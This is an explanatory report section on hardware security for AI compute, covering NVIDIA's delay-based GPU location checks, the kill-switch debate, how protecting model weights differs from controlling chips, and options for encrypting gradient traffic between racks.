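NVIDIA introduced its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. At the time, the company would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA presented it as a tool against smuggling and made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, but gave no start date for the requirement. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

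The software judges location from server data and communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Delay is useful because no signal travels faster than light. If a trusted server at a known place sends a challenge and receives the reply after a time *t*, the GPU's distance *d* from that server must satisfy

*d ≤ ct/2*

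where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after one millisecond therefore puts the GPU within 150 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the GPU seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows.

The check must also establish which GPU replied, or the smuggler could leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer in its place. Remote attestation already establishes this, because only the genuine GPU can sign the server's challenge with its key. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence verifies identity as well as location, presumably with the same keys. Signing takes time, and any delay the server cannot account for makes the location estimate less precise.

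*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). That is enough to detect a GPU's move from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not one across the strait from Singapore to Johor. It is far too coarse for a key server to check whether a machine is inside a particular guarded building.

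Industry has argued about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

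### The argument over kill switches

A kill switch would let someone disable a GPU remotely. NVIDIA rejected the idea in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking features in the H20, a chip it sold in China. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, which an attacker could find and use against everyone who owns the chip. The company compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip.

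NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, such as monitoring tools. It can fix flaws in that software after release, whereas a hardware flaw lasts for the chip's lifetime. This is a good argument against a secret or permanent off switch, but a weaker one against location checks, which can run in software and cannot turn anything off. Some neoclouds must also now install Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional.

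NVIDIA already has a limited power of the same kind. If it revokes a GPU's certificate, any key server that checks for revocation will not send weights to that GPU. Revocation is much milder than a kill switch, because the owner can still use the chip for work that doesn't need attestation. But an attacker who took over the revocation service could stop laboratories from loading models on large numbers of GPUs.

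Ho, unlike NVIDIA, wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters in case a model misbehaves. They disagree less than it sounds, because NVIDIA was objecting to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, while Ho's switch would presumably belong to the company running the cluster.

### Protecting weights and controlling chips

Both jobs start from a root of trust and a signed report, but they serve different people:

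| | Protecting weights | Controlling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The model's owner | A government, or the parties to an agreement |
| Who is the adversary | The machine's operator, or an intruder | The chip's owner, or a smuggler |
| What the report should show | That approved software is running in a TEE | Where the chip is, or how its owner uses it |
| What happens after a failed check | The key server keeps the key | An inspection, a penalty or, in some proposals, a disabled chip |

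Physical attacks are harder to prevent when controlling chips than when protecting weights. A laboratory can refuse to send weights to a suspicious machine, but a smuggler already has the chip and can take as long as necessary to attack it. Tamper protection good enough for chip control would therefore also help protect weights, but confirming a chip's location does not stop a cloud administrator from copying a model.

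The two aims can also conflict. The SL5 draft forbids any outside network connection to the enclave that holds the weights, but a location check by signal requires one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required location features would give attackers a new way in. An inspection would suit an isolated site abroad better, and the House committee's text would let the Commerce Department choose that method.

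Supporters of tracking also see a commercial benefit. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that regulators can safely approve more exports if they can check where chips are.

### One vendor or open designs

A single vendor can move quickly. NVIDIA owns NVLink, so it could add encryption without waiting for a standards body. Direct access between the GPU and a virtual machine's memory has taken longer because it also depends on PCI-SIG, other companies' CPUs and Linux. Customers also know which company has to fix a failure on an NVIDIA rack.

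NVIDIA designs the GPU, writes most of its firmware, certifies its identity, publishes the list of acceptable measurements and runs the service that compares them. A mistake or break-in at NVIDIA could therefore affect several of these checks at once, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. Customers outside the US also have to consider what the US government might require of the company.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes that, under international agreements on AI, accelerators carry a mechanism that checks compliance automatically. Its code would be fully open source so that every party could audit it, and the mechanism would have to resist tampering even by states. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept a closed mechanism from one side's leading chip maker, but an open design has to satisfy more people before anyone can build it.

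To protect its weights, a laboratory does not need every part of a GPU to be open. The root of trust and the verifier determine whether a machine gets the key, and both are small enough for outsiders to review thoroughly. An open root of trust such as Caliptra, a verifier run by the laboratory itself, and outside access to the rest of the firmware would remove much of the need to trust NVIDIA's claims. NVIDIA would still set the schedule for GPU design, and the laboratory fully controls only the verifier today.

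### Encrypted traffic between racks in 2027

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a trillion-weight model across 139 racks next year, on machines whose operator it doesn't trust. As in the earlier example, each GPU sends 55 gigabytes of gradients per step, or 220 gigabytes for a tray of four. The laboratory has four main options:

| Option | How to get it | Does it keep the operator out? | Sending time per step |
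|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt in the network card | Buy | Only if the laboratory controls the card | About 2.2 seconds |
| Encrypt in the CPU's confidential virtual machine | Build on released software | Yes, apart from physical attacks | About 18 seconds |
| The same, but exchange gradients every ten steps | Build, and change the training method | Yes, apart from physical attacks | About 1.8 seconds on average |
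| Send protected data straight from the GPU to the card | Wait for NVIDIA | Unclear until NVIDIA documents it | Unknown |

The first figure assumes one 800-gigabit card per tray running at full speed. The second is the earlier estimate for virtual machines with one GPU each, so a newer system may do better.

The laboratory would have to start the second option on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, because NVIDIA has not confirmed the rack-wide software for Vera Rubin. Encrypting the gradients on the GPU with the laboratory's own program probably wouldn't save time, because the CPU would still have to remove the copy engines' layer of encryption before passing the data on.

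The laboratory cannot build the fourth option because NVIDIA controls the firmware and driver that block direct transfers to the card. The laboratory can ask for a purchase contract that sets a delivery date for the software and lets it cancel part of the order if the software is late. NVIDIA can easily refuse one customer while chips are scarce, but refusing would be harder if several laboratories asked for the same clause or a government buyer joined them.
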